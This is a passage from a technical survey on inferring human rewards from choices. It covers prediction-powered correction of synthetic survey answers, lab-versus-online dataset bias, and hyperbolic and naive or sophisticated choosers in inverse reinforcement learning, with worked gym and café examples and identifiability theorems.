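Researchers can also train a model on synthetic data first and then correct it with human choices. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) did this for choices between gambles. Bourgin and colleagues started with BEAST, a psychological model that combines a gamble's average payoff with several biases, such as expecting the worst outcome or treating all outcomes as equally likely. They used BEAST to predict how often people would choose each option in roughly 100,000 invented problems, and trained a neural network to reproduce those predictions. They then continued training the network on real choices, in very small steps so that it would keep most of what it had learned.

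On a small benchmark of laboratory choices, the typical error (the root-mean-square difference between the predicted and actual share of people choosing an option) was 7.3 percentage points. It was 9.9 points for BEAST alone and 23.5 for the best standard machine-learning method trained only on the human data, without help from psychology.

Bourgin and colleagues then collected a much larger dataset, choices13k, with 242,879 choices on 13,006 problems, and measured how the benefit of the synthetic data changed as the human data grew.

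| Human problems used for training | Typical error without synthetic data | Typical error with synthetic data first |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 | 19.7 points | 12.6 points |
| About 10,400 | 9.7 points | 9.7 points |

The network learned most of what it needed from the theory when it had only 100 problems, but could learn nearly all of it from people when it had 10,400. Starting with synthetic data still made training faster.

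The method is most useful when human data are scarce, which is also when errors in the theory are hardest to correct. Suppose a researcher trained a network on simulated choices by naive hyperbolic discounters and then on 100 human choices, none of which repeated a question after a delay. The network might still predict preference reversals, but only because the theory predicts them. Like Centaur, Bourgin and colleagues' network predicts choices without returning a reward.

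### Correcting many synthetic answers with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference uses human choices to measure the error in synthetic ones directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for any setting with many easily obtained predictions and a few trusted measurements. To estimate an average, the researcher averages the predictions and adds the average of measurement minus prediction across the cases that have both.

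Suppose a researcher wants to know how many people would choose lunch at the café over a donut. A language model chooses for 10,000 people based on their descriptions and picks the café 70% of the time. For another 200 people from the same population, the researcher collects both the model's choice and the person's own. If the café is scored as 1 and the donut as 0, the person's choice minus the model's averages −0.12, with a standard deviation of 0.40. The two therefore disagree in about 35 of the 200 cases, mostly because the model chose the café and the person chose the donut.

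The corrected estimate is 0.70 − 0.12 = 0.58. Its standard error combines the uncertainty in the correction with the uncertainty in the synthetic average:

√(0.40²/200 + 0.21/10,000) = √(0.000800 + 0.000021) ≈ 0.029

The 0.21 is 0.7 × 0.3, the variance of a yes-or-no choice with a 70% chance of yes. If 58% of the 200 people chose the café, the standard error from their answers alone would be √(0.58 × 0.42/200) ≈ 0.035. The corrected estimate is as precise as one from about 297 people. If the researcher treated the 10,000 synthetic choices as real, the standard error would be below 0.005, but the estimate would be 12 points too high.

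The researcher can use the synthetic choices to check whether the 200 people are unusual. Suppose the model had chosen the café for 73% of them, and 61% had chosen it themselves. The researcher could tell that this group probably contained too many café-lovers, and the corrected estimate would still be 0.70 − (0.73 − 0.61) = 0.58.

Generating a million synthetic choices instead of 10,000 would reduce the standard error only from 0.0287 to 0.0283, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 people. The gain depends on how closely the model's choices track those of individual people, and it vanishes if the standard deviation of the differences between the two reaches about 0.49. If the model still chose the café 70% of the time but its choices were unrelated to people's, the standard deviation would be about 0.67 and the standard error 0.048, which is worse than ignoring the model.

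Later versions prevent this loss by giving the synthetic answers less weight when they predict poorly. With the best weight, n people and N synthetic answers are worth

n / (1 − ρ² · N/(N + n))

people, where ρ is the correlation between the model's answers and people's.

| Correlation ρ | What 200 people plus 10,000 synthetic answers are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 200 people |
| 0.2 | 208 people |
| 0.4 | 237 people |
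| 0.65, as in the café example | 341 people |
| 0.9 | 971 people |

A bias that is the same for everyone does no harm here, because the correction removes it. A model that overstated everyone's chance of choosing the café by 12 points could still be very useful if it ranked people correctly.

The method can also correct a simple reward estimate. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a version for logistic regression, which has the same form as the Boltzmann rule when there are two options. Using the language model's 70%, β times the gap in value between the café and the donut would be about 0.85, but using the corrected 58%, it is about 0.32. The correction removes only the language model's error. If people don't choose by the Boltzmann rule, the researcher gets a more precise estimate, but it may not reflect the actual gap in value.

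### What the correction has gained in practice

Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), cited in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), call a study that combines people with language models a "mixed subjects design". Several studies tested the idea in 2026. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) extends the correction to more complicated prediction errors and reports improvements over earlier methods on four real datasets. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), simulated participants recovered the direction of treatment effects in three foreign-policy experiments. They could be informative even when they got the size of an effect wrong, and Zhu and colleagues recommend using them to choose which treatments to test on people.

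The most detailed test had less encouraging results. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) simulated the participants in two field trials that had encouraged people in Sweden and Ghana to get vaccinated against COVID-19. They used GPT-4o and four open models, and also trained some of them on related studies, a fifth of the trial's own data, or both.

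In Sweden, adding synthetic predictions improved precision as much as recruiting up to 15% more participants would have, or about 250 on top of 1,657. The formula above predicted the gains almost exactly. But an ordinary logistic regression on four questions about attitudes to vaccines came within three percentage points of the best language model's gain in every group. In Ghana, where vaccination depended heavily on the village, no gain was distinguishable from zero. Spreading the same number of human participants over more villages would have reduced the standard error by 31 to 41%, far more than any of the models did.

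Batistoni and colleagues also found that asking a model for a probability works better than asking it for a choice. When they replaced each predicted probability with a random yes or no drawn from it, the average gain in Sweden for models trained on the trial's own data fell from 10% to 2%. In the café example, a researcher should therefore record the model's 70% probability that someone chooses the café, instead of having the model pick once.

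Prior training on related data, which helped Bourgin and colleagues, did not reliably help here. In Sweden, models trained only on the trial's own data predicted individual decisions moderately well. Models trained first on related trials and surveys, and then on the trial's data, lost almost all of that ability. They apparently learned patterns in the first stage that the smaller second stage did not correct.

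The models were worst at predicting how people would respond to a change. A payment of 200 Swedish kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the participants held back for testing. The four models trained only on related studies predicted changes of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. After training on part of the Swedish trial, the models matched overall vaccination rates well, but their estimates of the payment's effect followed chance fluctuations in that part of the data. Across all the treatments, their errors were no smaller than a forecast of no effect could produce by chance. The models were a year or more old, and newer ones may do better. But a model that matches how often people choose something may not predict how they would respond to a change in its price.

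### Which people supply the correction

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the people who supply the correction come from the population the researcher wants to describe. Human datasets can differ from each other almost as much as synthetic data differ from human data. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) compared two datasets that used the same kind of gambles. One was choices13k, which Bourgin and colleagues had collected online from paid workers, and the other came from a laboratory.

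They trained neural networks on either laboratory or online choices and tested them on both. A network trained on laboratory choices had a typical error of 7.3 points on new laboratory problems and 16.6 on online ones. One trained on online choices had a typical error of 11.4 points on online problems and 13.9 on laboratory ones. Every model they trained, including those with simpler designs, did better on the dataset it was trained on, so the difference probably comes from the choices rather than from one network's design.

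Laboratory and online participants differed most when one gamble was clearly better. Thomas and colleagues give an example in which option A pays $12, $14 or $96 with probabilities of 5%, 5% and 90%, and option B pays $12, $90 or $96 with probabilities of 10%, 5% and 85%. A is at least as likely as B to pay any given amount or more. For nearly all gambles of this kind, laboratory participants chose the better option between 84% and 100% of the time, compared with 62% to 97% for online participants.

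Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online workers chose more randomly than the laboratory participants. They took the network trained on laboratory data, assumed that some online workers guessed, and reduced the log-odds of everyone else's choices. The best fit had 27.6% of workers guessing and multiplied the others' log-odds by 0.62. These adjustments closed more than half the gap with networks trained on the online data.

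These adjustments can change a recovered reward considerably. If 95% of laboratory participants choose an option, the model predicts that about 86% of the online workers who aren't guessing will choose it. Including the guessers lowers the share to 76%. Under the Boltzmann rule, β times the gap in value is 2.9 for the laboratory group and 1.2 for the online group. A researcher who assumed the same β for both would conclude that online workers care much less about the difference, when some of them may not have been paying attention.

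A good fit doesn't prove that a quarter of the workers guessed, though random choice is a reasonable explanation. The laboratory and online settings also differed in other ways. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019) describes later laboratory sessions with a similar design and pool of participants. Most of those participants were undergraduates at two Israeli universities. They spent about 45 minutes on the experiment and received the outcome of one randomly chosen decision plus a fee for attending. The online workers received 75 cents and a tenth of the winnings from one problem. Students in a laboratory may be more attentive, but they aren't a representative sample of people either.

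Which people the researcher recruits therefore matters in any design that mixes synthetic and human data. If a language model predicted the laboratory figure of 95% and the researcher corrected it with data from 200 online workers, the estimate would move to about 76%. The corrected estimate would be right for a study of online workers, but the original prediction would be closer for a study of what attentive people choose.

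## Fitting a reward to a time-inconsistent chooser

The gym example used known rewards to predict each chooser's actions, whereas fitting a reward means inferring it from observed actions. Suppose a researcher knows that buying a membership is worth −1, exercising −16 and going home 0, and that the person weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1+t). The researcher doesn't know E, the value of enjoying the benefits, but sees the person buy a membership and then go home.

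If she is naive and never chooses by mistake, each of her choices puts a limit on E. She bought because the full plan looked better than going home, and she left because exercising no longer did:

−1 − 16/2 + E/3 > 0, so E > 27

−16 + E/2 < 0, so E < 32

A noiseless exponential discounter never abandons a plan, so no value of E would make one act this way. Such a person would buy a membership and then go home only if buying itself were worth at least 0. A researcher who assumed exponential discounting and inferred the value of buying from her choices would therefore conclude that she likes buying memberships. An assistant acting on that conclusion might buy her another.

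| What the person does | Naive | Sophisticated | Resolute | Exponential, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes home at once | E below 27 | E below 32 | E below 27 | E below 19 |
| Buys, then goes home | E from 27 to 32 | Never | Never | Never |
| Buys and exercises | E above 32 | E above 32 | E above 27 | E above 19 |

The sophisticated chooser is the hardest to interpret because with E = 30 she goes home at once, as someone who gets nothing out of exercise would.

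Offering a binding commitment can distinguish these two people. Suppose that before buying, the person can sign a contract that forces her to exercise. The sophisticated chooser values the full plan at 1 and going home at 0, so she would pay up to 1 for the contract. In general she would pay up to E/3 − 9, so an observer can calculate E exactly from her highest price, rather than only a range. The naive chooser would pay nothing, because she expects to exercise anyway. The resolute and exponential choosers would also pay nothing, as would anyone for whom the plan isn't worth carrying out.

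Someone who will pay for commitment must therefore be a sophisticated chooser with E between 27 and 32, whereas a refusal rules out only that type. Real people's decisions about commitment are much harder to interpret, as researchers found in experiments with typing and transcription tasks.

### Inferring the reward and the bias together

The limits on E depend on how steeply the person discounts. With weights of 1/(1+kt) and k = 0.5, a naive chooser who buys and goes home must have an E between 23.3 and 24. With k = 2, the range is 31.7 to 48. If k is below about 0.4, no value of E would produce this behaviour. The researcher can therefore rule out some combinations of k and E, but can't determine either value.

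Evans and colleagues deal with this by inferring everything at once. They describe a person by five unknowns: her rewards U, her beliefs p about the world (such as whether a shop is open), her type Y (consistent, naive or sophisticated), her discount parameter k and her noise parameter α. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each combination:

P(U, p, Y, k, α | actions) ∝ P(actions | U, p, Y, k, α) · P(U, p, Y, k, α)

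The first factor on the right is the probability that such a person would act as observed, computed by running the program for the naive or sophisticated chooser. The second is the prior, the probability of that combination before seeing any actions. Evans and colleagues used uniform priors within fixed limits, divided the continuous unknowns into a grid and evaluated every combination.

In the gym example, with a noise parameter of 1, a person who buys a membership and then goes home could be a naive chooser or an exponential discounter who gets nothing from exercise. A naive chooser with E = 30 buys with probability 0.73 and then goes home with probability 0.73, so the probability of both is 0.53. The exponential discounter buys by mistake with probability 0.27 and then almost certainly goes home, so the probability of both is about 0.27. One wasted membership therefore roughly doubles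 the odds in favour of the naive explanation, and ten wasted memberships multiply them by about 950.

If the noise is also unknown, the second explanation becomes more plausible. A careless exponential discounter with a noise parameter of about 0.2 would buy and go home 43% of the time. How quickly the researcher comes to believe in time inconsistency therefore depends on how much carelessness the prior allows.

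Evans and colleagues found the same dependence in their lunch example. A walker ate at a chain of donut shops twice and once took the long way round to the vegetarian café. A model without time inconsistency implies that the walker prefers donuts and that the café trip was noise. The full model gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker prefers the café, and this rose when the prior made high noise less likely. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% also thought the walker preferred the café. That is too close to half to support the model strongly, but it suggests that people don't simply count meals.

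Bayesian inference also gives less weight to explanations that work only for a narrow range of rewards. If the prior on E is uniform from 0 to 60, only 8% of noiseless naive choosers with k = 1 would buy and go home. Another explanation, such as that she thought the gym had a pool and left when she found out it didn't, could easily be more probable because it works for many more values of E.

Evans and colleagues asked people to explain Alice's and Beth's walks without telling them what the walkers knew. Both the people and the model favoured false beliefs or ordinary preferences over time inconsistency. For example, the walker might not have known about the nearer shop. In another experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew the area and had chosen the café on two earlier trips, and they rated temptation as the best explanation. So a researcher who wants to detect time inconsistency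 should first find out what the person knew.

### What unlimited data would settle

Suppose now that the researcher has watched so many visits by the noisy naive chooser that the probabilities are known exactly: she buys 73% of the time, and 27% of the time she exercises after buying. The log-odds are 1 and −1. If β = 1 and the discount function is known, the researcher can solve for both the value of exercising, X, and E:

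−1 + X/2 + E/3 = 1

X + E/2 = −1

The only solution is X = −16 and E = 30. An exponential discounter's choices would not separate the cost of exercising, X, from its benefit, E, no matter how many visits she made. For her, the plan at the start is worth −1 + γ(X + γE), and exercising after buying is worth X + γE, so both choices depend on the same sum. The naive chooser weighs the cost and benefit differently at different moments, so her choices determine both.

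*Human irrationality* describes another case in which a bias helps an observer infer rewards. A person stands near a hole, with rewards of different sizes beyond it. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are, but an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. An observer can therefore learn which reward a person prefers only from the optimist's move.

The gym calculation is sensitive to errors, though. With 100 visits instead of unlimited data, the standard error of E would be about 3. The calculation also assumes that buying costs exactly 1 and that going home is worth 0 with or without a membership. Skalse and Abate worked out what remains uncertain when a researcher makes no such assumptions about the reward.

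Because Boltzmann probabilities depend only on differences in value between the available actions, two rewards produce the same noisy behaviour exactly when the values they give to actions satisfy

Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

where Φ(s) can be any number for each state but must be the same for all actions in it. For the naive chooser, Q is the value of an action followed by whatever plan looks best now. For the sophisticated chooser, it is the value of the action followed by what she will really want to do later, with ties split evenly. Skalse and Abate prove that for every choice of Φ there is a reward that fits, which they construct by working backwards from the last step. The data thus leave one free number for each state, and more data won't fix it.

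An exponential discounter's choices also fit more than one reward, but this is mostly harmless because all of those rewards lead to the same best policy if the discount rate stays the same. They can lead to different policies when used with a different discount function. Changing the discount function is natural when the person is time-inconsistent, since an assistant that copied her discounting would also copy her change of mind.

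In the gym example, fitting a reward to a time-inconsistent chooser can go wrong if we add 12 to the reward for buying and subtract 24 from the rewards for both exercising and going home after buying.

| | Original reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | −1 | 11 |
| Exercise | −16 | −40 |
| Go home after buying | 0 | −24 |
| Enjoy | 30 | 30 |
| Go home without buying | 0 | 0 |
| At the start, naive value of buying | 1 | 1 |
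| After buying, exercising minus going home | −1 | −1 |
| Full plan at the start with γ = 0.9 | 8.9 | −0.7 |

At the start, the 24 is one step away, so the hyperbolic chooser halves it and it cancels the 12. After buying, the 24 applies to both options, so it doesn't affect her choice. The noisy naive chooser therefore behaves the same under both rewards, as do the sophisticated and resolute ones. But an assistant planning for her with γ = 0.9 would count the 24 as 21.6, so it would send her to the gym under the original reward and keep her at home under the altered one.

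Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. Let f and g each be any of the three noisy choosers, with discount functions d₁ and d₂. For every reward R₁, there is another reward R₂ such that

f(R₁, d₁) = f(R₂, d₁) but g(R₁, d₂) ≠ g(R₂, d₂)

Both rewards produce the same observed behaviour but different behaviour under the new discount function. Some choices of R₂ also have a different best policy from R₁ under exponential discounting, as in the gym example.

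Their Theorem 9 covers almost any environment, as long as the chooser's actions affect the chance of reaching at least one state before the end. It requires the two discount functions to give different weights to a reward one step away. With k = 1, that weight is 1/2, the same as with γ = 0.5, so the theorem doesn't apply to that comparison. Theorem 8 partly covers this case. If the discount functions differ at any delay the environment allows, some environment has the problem, though perhaps not the one the researcher is studying.

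The example for Theorem 8 is a corridor with a single choice at its entrance. Suppose leaving at once becomes worth 1 more and a prize nine steps away becomes worth 10 more. A hyperbolic chooser with k = 1 gives the prize a weight of 1/10, so both options gain 1 and her choice doesn't change. For an exponential discounter with γ = 0.9, the extra 10 is worth about 3.9, so the corridor becomes more attractive.

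These theorems assume finitely many states and actions, and an episodic environment, in which every sequence ends within a fixed number of steps whatever the person does. Such an environment can represent a trip to the gym but not a life with no fixed end. One reason to require episodes is that the hyperbolic weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, … add up to infinity, so an endless stream of rewards may have infinite value.

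Even sequences that are certain to end can cause difficulties if they have no fixed end time. In one example by Skalse and Abate, a person can take a small reward and almost always get to choose again, or start a long wait for a big one. If she expects to keep taking the small reward, doing so is worth 3.01, and waiting is better at 3.33. If she expects to start waiting next time, taking the small reward first is better still, at 4.13. A sophisticated chooser can't settle on either option, so she has to choose at random. A researcher might mistake this randomness for ordinary noise.

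The theorems prove that a misleading reward exists, but not that every inference will fail badly, because the researcher may have good reasons to reject that reward. The altered gym reward assigns a gain of 11 to buying a membership and a loss of 24 to being a member, even for members who go straight home. A price list and some common sense are enough to reject those values. It is harder to reject a misleading reward for a smoker, because the researcher has no comparable figures for cravings.

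### How economists try to identify present bias

Skalse and Abate assume the researcher knows the discount function. If k is unknown, the two probabilities from the gym fit several people equally well, even when the values of buying and going home are fixed.

| k | Exercise | Enjoy | Exercise rate after buying if benefits are 10% likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −33 | 48 | 90% |
| 1 | −16 | 30 | 62% |
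| 2 | −9.75 | 26.25 | 47% |

Economists met this problem in dynamic discrete choice models. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that choices don't determine the rewards in such models unless the researcher already knows the discounting, the distribution of the unobserved influences and the value of one option. They also studied using an exclusion restriction to learn the discounting from data. This is the assumption that some feature of a person's situation affects what happens later but not how good or bad things are now.

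In the last column of the table, for example, a hypothetical second group finds exercise just as unpleasant but is 10% more likely to benefit, say because of a family history of heart trouble. All three rows predict the same behaviour for the first group but very different behaviour for the second. The researcher can therefore use how much the two groups' behaviour differs to infer how much weight people give to a benefit one step away. The method fails if the family history also makes exercise more unpleasant.

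Fang and Wang (2015), in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, extended an existing estimation method to people who may be present-biased and may not know it. They applied it to women's decisions about whether to have a mammogram, which has immediate downsides and later benefits. They also stated a proposition that exclusion restrictions would identify the model generically (roughly, in all but exceptional cases).

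Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on “Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting”*, found that the proposition doesn't establish this. Under its definition of "generic", a model can count as generically identified even if the data never identify it, and they give an example. They also found that the proof is incorrect and incomplete. Exclusion restrictions can still work, as they do in the gym example, but a researcher has to check identification for the model at hand rather than cite the proposition as a guarantee.

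Aprajit Mahajan, Christian Michel and Alessandro Tarozzi instead collected extra information. In a study of insecticide-treated bed nets in rural India, they combined survey answers with a field intervention to estimate how many people were time-consistent, naive and sophisticated.

Heidhues and Strack (2021) proved in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* that, without further assumptions, present bias can't be detected from when people finish a task. Researchers have also tried this approach, because people with present bias put off unpleasant work. In the paper's model, a person can complete a task on any day until a deadline, with a net benefit drawn at random each day from the same distribution. Whatever her present bias, and whether or not she foresees it, her chance of finishing on a given day, if she hasn't already, never falls as the deadline approaches. Conversely,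 any pattern in which this chance never falls fits any degree of present bias, given a suitable distribution of benefits.

Suppose a person has two days left to do a task that earns pay worth 10 at a later date. Each day, the task would take low, medium or high effort, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%.

| | Worker with no present bias | Worker with a present-bias factor of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
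| Possible costs | 2, 8 or 20 | 2, 6 or 20 |
| Highest cost accepted on day 1 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Highest cost accepted on day 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Finishes on day 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Finishes on day 2 if not already done | 80% | 80% |

Both workers do the task on the first day only if the cost is low, and on the second day unless it is high. An observer who sees only the completion dates can't tell them apart. An earlier version, *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019), shows that this can happen with ordinary cost distributions. With costs drawn from two log-normal distributions, a consistent person looks almost identical in every period to one with a present-bias factor of 0.7.

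The gym member's time inconsistency was easier to identify because the researcher knew the costs and saw her abandon a plan. Completion dates alone don't show the costs or whether someone abandoned a plan. Some experiments record the plan by asking people to make one in advance and then choose again on the day.

### Other models of the same behaviour

A person can discount hyperbolically without changing her mind. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) interprets discounting as the risk that a reward will disappear before the person gets it. She would discount exponentially if she knew the daily risk, but when she doesn't, averaging over the possible risks gives a hyperbolic curve. Each day that passes without a loss is also evidence that the risk is low, so she becomes more patient.

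In the gym example, such a person weights enjoyment by 1/3 at the start. Once she has bought the membership and nothing has gone wrong, the weight rises to (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. Exercising is then worth −16 + 20 = 4, so she exercises. Because she is a resolute chooser, this explanation can't account for someone who buys the membership but goes home instead of exercising.

Schultheis and colleagues also turn inverse reinforcement learning around. Their method takes the reward as given and infers the discount function. At the moment a person switches from one action to another, the two should be worth the same to her, so the method looks for a discount function that makes their values as close as possible at each recorded switch. They tried it on two simulated tasks, one about saving or spending and one about moving a point along a line. The error was low near the true parameters, and the computed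 gradients mostly pointed towards them. They used no human data, although they planned to. (*Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper whose title sounds closely related, concerns hyperbolic geometry, not discounting.)

Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, instead explains changes of mind by a conflict between two sets of rewards. System 1 is fast and automatic, and System 2 is slow and deliberate. In the main example, a dieter chooses between a donut and a kale smoothie. System 1's reward is 1 for the donut and 0 for the kale, while System 2's is −1 and 1. The dieter chooses the snack a with the highest value of

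r₂(a) − ψ · (r₁(a*) − r₁(a))

Here a* is the option System 1 prefers, the donut, and ψ is the cost of self-control. The donut is worth −1 and the kale 1 − ψ, so a dieter choosing what to eat now picks the kale if ψ is at most 2. If she chooses today what to eat tomorrow, System 1 discounts the outcome more steeply than System 2 does. With discount factors of 0.6 for System 1 and 0.99 for System 2, she picks the kale if ψ is at most 3.3. A dieter with ψ = 3 will therefore eat a donut now and order kale for tomorrow.

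Peysakhovich put this dieter on a grid with ψ = 5 and sampled 50 noisy walks from every starting square. She ate the donut when she started close to it, but otherwise walked around it to reach the kale. Even with plenty of data and the true discount rates, IRL that assumed a rational chooser inferred that she likes donuts. An assistant using this reward would offer her a donut when, by System 2's reward, she would be better off with nothing.

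Fitting the same model that had produced the data correctly showed that only System 1 favours donuts. The model has a naive version, in which System 1 ignores that System 2 will control later actions, and a sophisticated version, in which System 1 takes this into account. Fitting the sophisticated version to naive data still ranked the snacks correctly, but fitting the naive version to sophisticated data did not.

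One attraction of the two-system model is its clear standard for what is good for the dieter, which is always System 2's reward. With hyperbolic discounting, someone has to decide whether her earlier or later choice counts. Peysakhovich acknowledges that using System 2's reward as the standard is an assumption, and fitting the model can't test it. A dieter who thinks she worries too much about her weight might well prefer System 1's choices.

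### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

All of these methods start from a short list of ways in which people might choose. Without such a list, the problem of the coffee drinker returns: a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out trivial ones, such as that the gym member wants nothing and just happens to act this way. Armstrong and Mindermann explain why. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to produce her behaviour. A trivial explanation needs that information and only a few extra lines of code, so it is close to the shortest possible. In symbols, if K is the length of the shortest program for a planner p and reward R, and c is a small constant that depends on the programming language, then for any p and R that fit,

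K(trivial explanation) ≤ K(p, R) + c

The explanation that people would consider reasonable is probably longer. It has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For instance, seeing an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account would have to include both effect sizes. It also depends on judgements about what counts as a mistake, which vary between cultures and sometimes change when a person reconsiders. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part as a conjecture. If it is right, a method that favours short programs will also favour the trivial explanations.

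Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, if the reward could be anything, then for any policy an assistant might follow, there is some reward under which the policy's loss is at least half the maximum. Evans and colleagues avoid this problem because their prior includes only people who try, however imperfectly, to get what they want.

Shah and colleagues tested how well a researcher can infer a reward under weaker assumptions. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, which takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. The network's layers repeatedly update the value of each square from its neighbours, as an ordinary planning program does, but the network learns the update rule from examples. Once the network has learned how a demonstrator plans, the researcher can hold it fixed and adjust the reward until the predicted policy matches the observed one.

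"On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" assumes that each demonstrator plans in the same way on similar maps. This isn't enough to identify the reward, because someone who maximizes a reward behaves the same on every map as someone who minimizes its negative. The paper therefore tests two methods, each with an additional assumption. The first assumes that some of the demonstrator's true rewards are known. It trains a network to model the demonstrator's planning from 7,000 policies and their true rewards, then uses the network to infer the rewards behind another 1,000 policies. The second method uses none of the demonstrator's true rewards and assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. Its network first learns to imitate 7,000 simulated optimal agents, and then the method adjusts the network and the inferred rewards together to fit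 8,000 biased policies.

Shah and colleagues ran these methods on 12 kinds of programmed demonstrator, consisting of six planners, each with and without Boltzmann noise. The scores are percentages of the best possible reward.

| Method | Naive, no noise | Naive, with noise | Average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal agents | 86.4 | 52.8 | 67.0 |
| Network trained on Boltzmann agents | 74.4 | 77.3 | 79.7 |
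| Learned planner, some rewards known | 91.1 | 98.5 | 89.5 |
| Learned planner, started from optimal | 87.5 | 75.8 | 86.4 |
| Learned planner, random start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact planning program, no bias | 96.1 | 47.7 | 71.9 |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average. But for the noisy naive demonstrator, the method without known rewards did no better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. The results for sophisticated demonstrators were similar.

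In Shah and colleagues' experiments, an exact planner did better than a learned one when the demonstrators had no noise, averaging 96% against 87% for the learned planner with known rewards. With noisy demonstrators, the exact planner averaged only 48%, against 92% for the learned one. Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning a bias was much smaller than the loss from using a neural network instead of an exact planner, which is too pessimistic a summary of these results. People's choices are noisy, so the comparison with noisy demonstrators is probably more relevant, although an exact planner that allowed for the right amount of noise might have done much better.

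The random start nearly demonstrates Armstrong and Mindermann's argument in practice. Without any push towards reasonable planning, the network and the reward could together fit the behaviour even though the reward was nearly worthless. Shah and colleagues also moved the walls and asked each method to predict the demonstrator's moves on the new maps. For the noiseless naive demonstrator, the randomly started method was right 71% of the time, the best of any method, while the learned planner with known rewards was right only 59% of the time. A researcher who chose the method with the best predictions, even on new maps, would therefore have ended up with a nearly worthless reward.

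The main obstacle to using this method with people is that it needs 7,000 known rewards. Games with assigned goals could supply some of them, if participants adopt those goals. But the planner learned from a game would also have to match how the same people plan in their own lives. Shah and colleagues think people probably have different biases in different tasks, so someone who always resists a tempting tile on a grid may still skip a workout.

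## What a wrong model of the chooser does to the reward

A behavioural model, whether assumed or learned from data, will differ somewhat from the way people decide. An IRL method adjusts the reward to make predicted behaviour match observed behaviour, so errors in the model end up in the reward. In an essay on the pitfalls of IRL, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café for a drink when it has already closed. A method that assumes she knew the opening hours would conclude that she wanted a walk, and an assistant using that reward would suggest more walks.

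In symbols, suppose a person with true reward R* behaves according to a rule g, and the researcher assumes a rule f. The method looks for a reward R_h that satisfies

f(R_h) = g(R*)

Researchers disagree about how far R_h can be from R* when f and g are nearly the same.

### When a small error stays small

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan studied how error in the behavioural model affects the recovered reward. They measured the model's error by its KL divergence from the person's behaviour. This is the logarithm of the ratio of the person's probability for an action to the model's, averaged over the actions the person takes. If a driver turns left 73% of the time, the divergence is about 0.11 for a model that predicts 50% and 0 for one that predicts 73%. They measured the error in the reward by the squared distance between the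 recovered parameters and the true ones.

The first theorem covers people who choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any model and any dataset, there is a possible demonstrator who differs from the model as little as we like, but whose recovered reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible.

In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. People with a reward parameter θ near 0 prefer low numbers, and people with θ near 1 prefer high ones. Suppose someone with θ near 0 is a billion times likelier than the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval around 1. If the dataset consists of a single choice, the number 1, the researcher will wrongly infer that θ is near 1. But if the interval is a trillionth wide, this person picks a number in it less than once in a thousand tries, so the model is almost right and the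 researcher's data is very unusual.

Hong and colleagues consider such cases contrived. Their second theorem assumes that the probabilities of actions are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, once raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further never makes the action likelier again. The expected error then satisfies

E[ ‖θ_h − θ*‖² ] ≤ (2/c) · D

Here θ_h and θ* are the recovered and true parameters, and D is the average divergence in the situations the person encounters. The constant c measures how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters move away from their best values.

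With unlimited data, the wrong model at the true reward fits the person's choices worse by exactly D than the right model would. The recovered reward is the one that fits best under the wrong model, so it fits at least as well as the true reward, but it can't fit better than the right model. The fits of the two rewards under the wrong model therefore differ by at most D. Under log-concavity, the fit worsens by at least c/2 times the squared distance from the recovered reward, so the squared distance between the recovered and true rewards is at most 2D/c.

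Log-concavity can fail even on a 3-by-3 grid. In another of their examples, moving up is worth θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger. If the alternative is worth 6, a person should move up only when θ is below 4 or above 6. Someone who nearly always moves up could have a very low θ or a very high one, and a slight error in the model might change the estimate from one to the other.

Hong and colleagues also limit D for particular biases. If the person discounts exponentially at rate γ* and the researcher assumes γ_h, their Corollary 5 gives

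D ≤ 2 · |A| · R_max · |γ_h − γ*| / ((1 − γ_h)(1 − γ*))

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest possible reward. With four actions, a maximum reward of 1, and rates of 0.99 and 0.90, the bound is 2 × 4 × 0.09 / (0.01 × 0.10) = 720. A model that gave all four actions equal probability would have a divergence of at most ln 4 ≈ 1.4, so the corollary guarantees nothing here. To bring the bound down to 0.1 when the true rate is 0.90, the researcher would have to know the rate to within about 0.0001. The actual divergence may be far smaller than the bound, but the corollary doesn't establish that.

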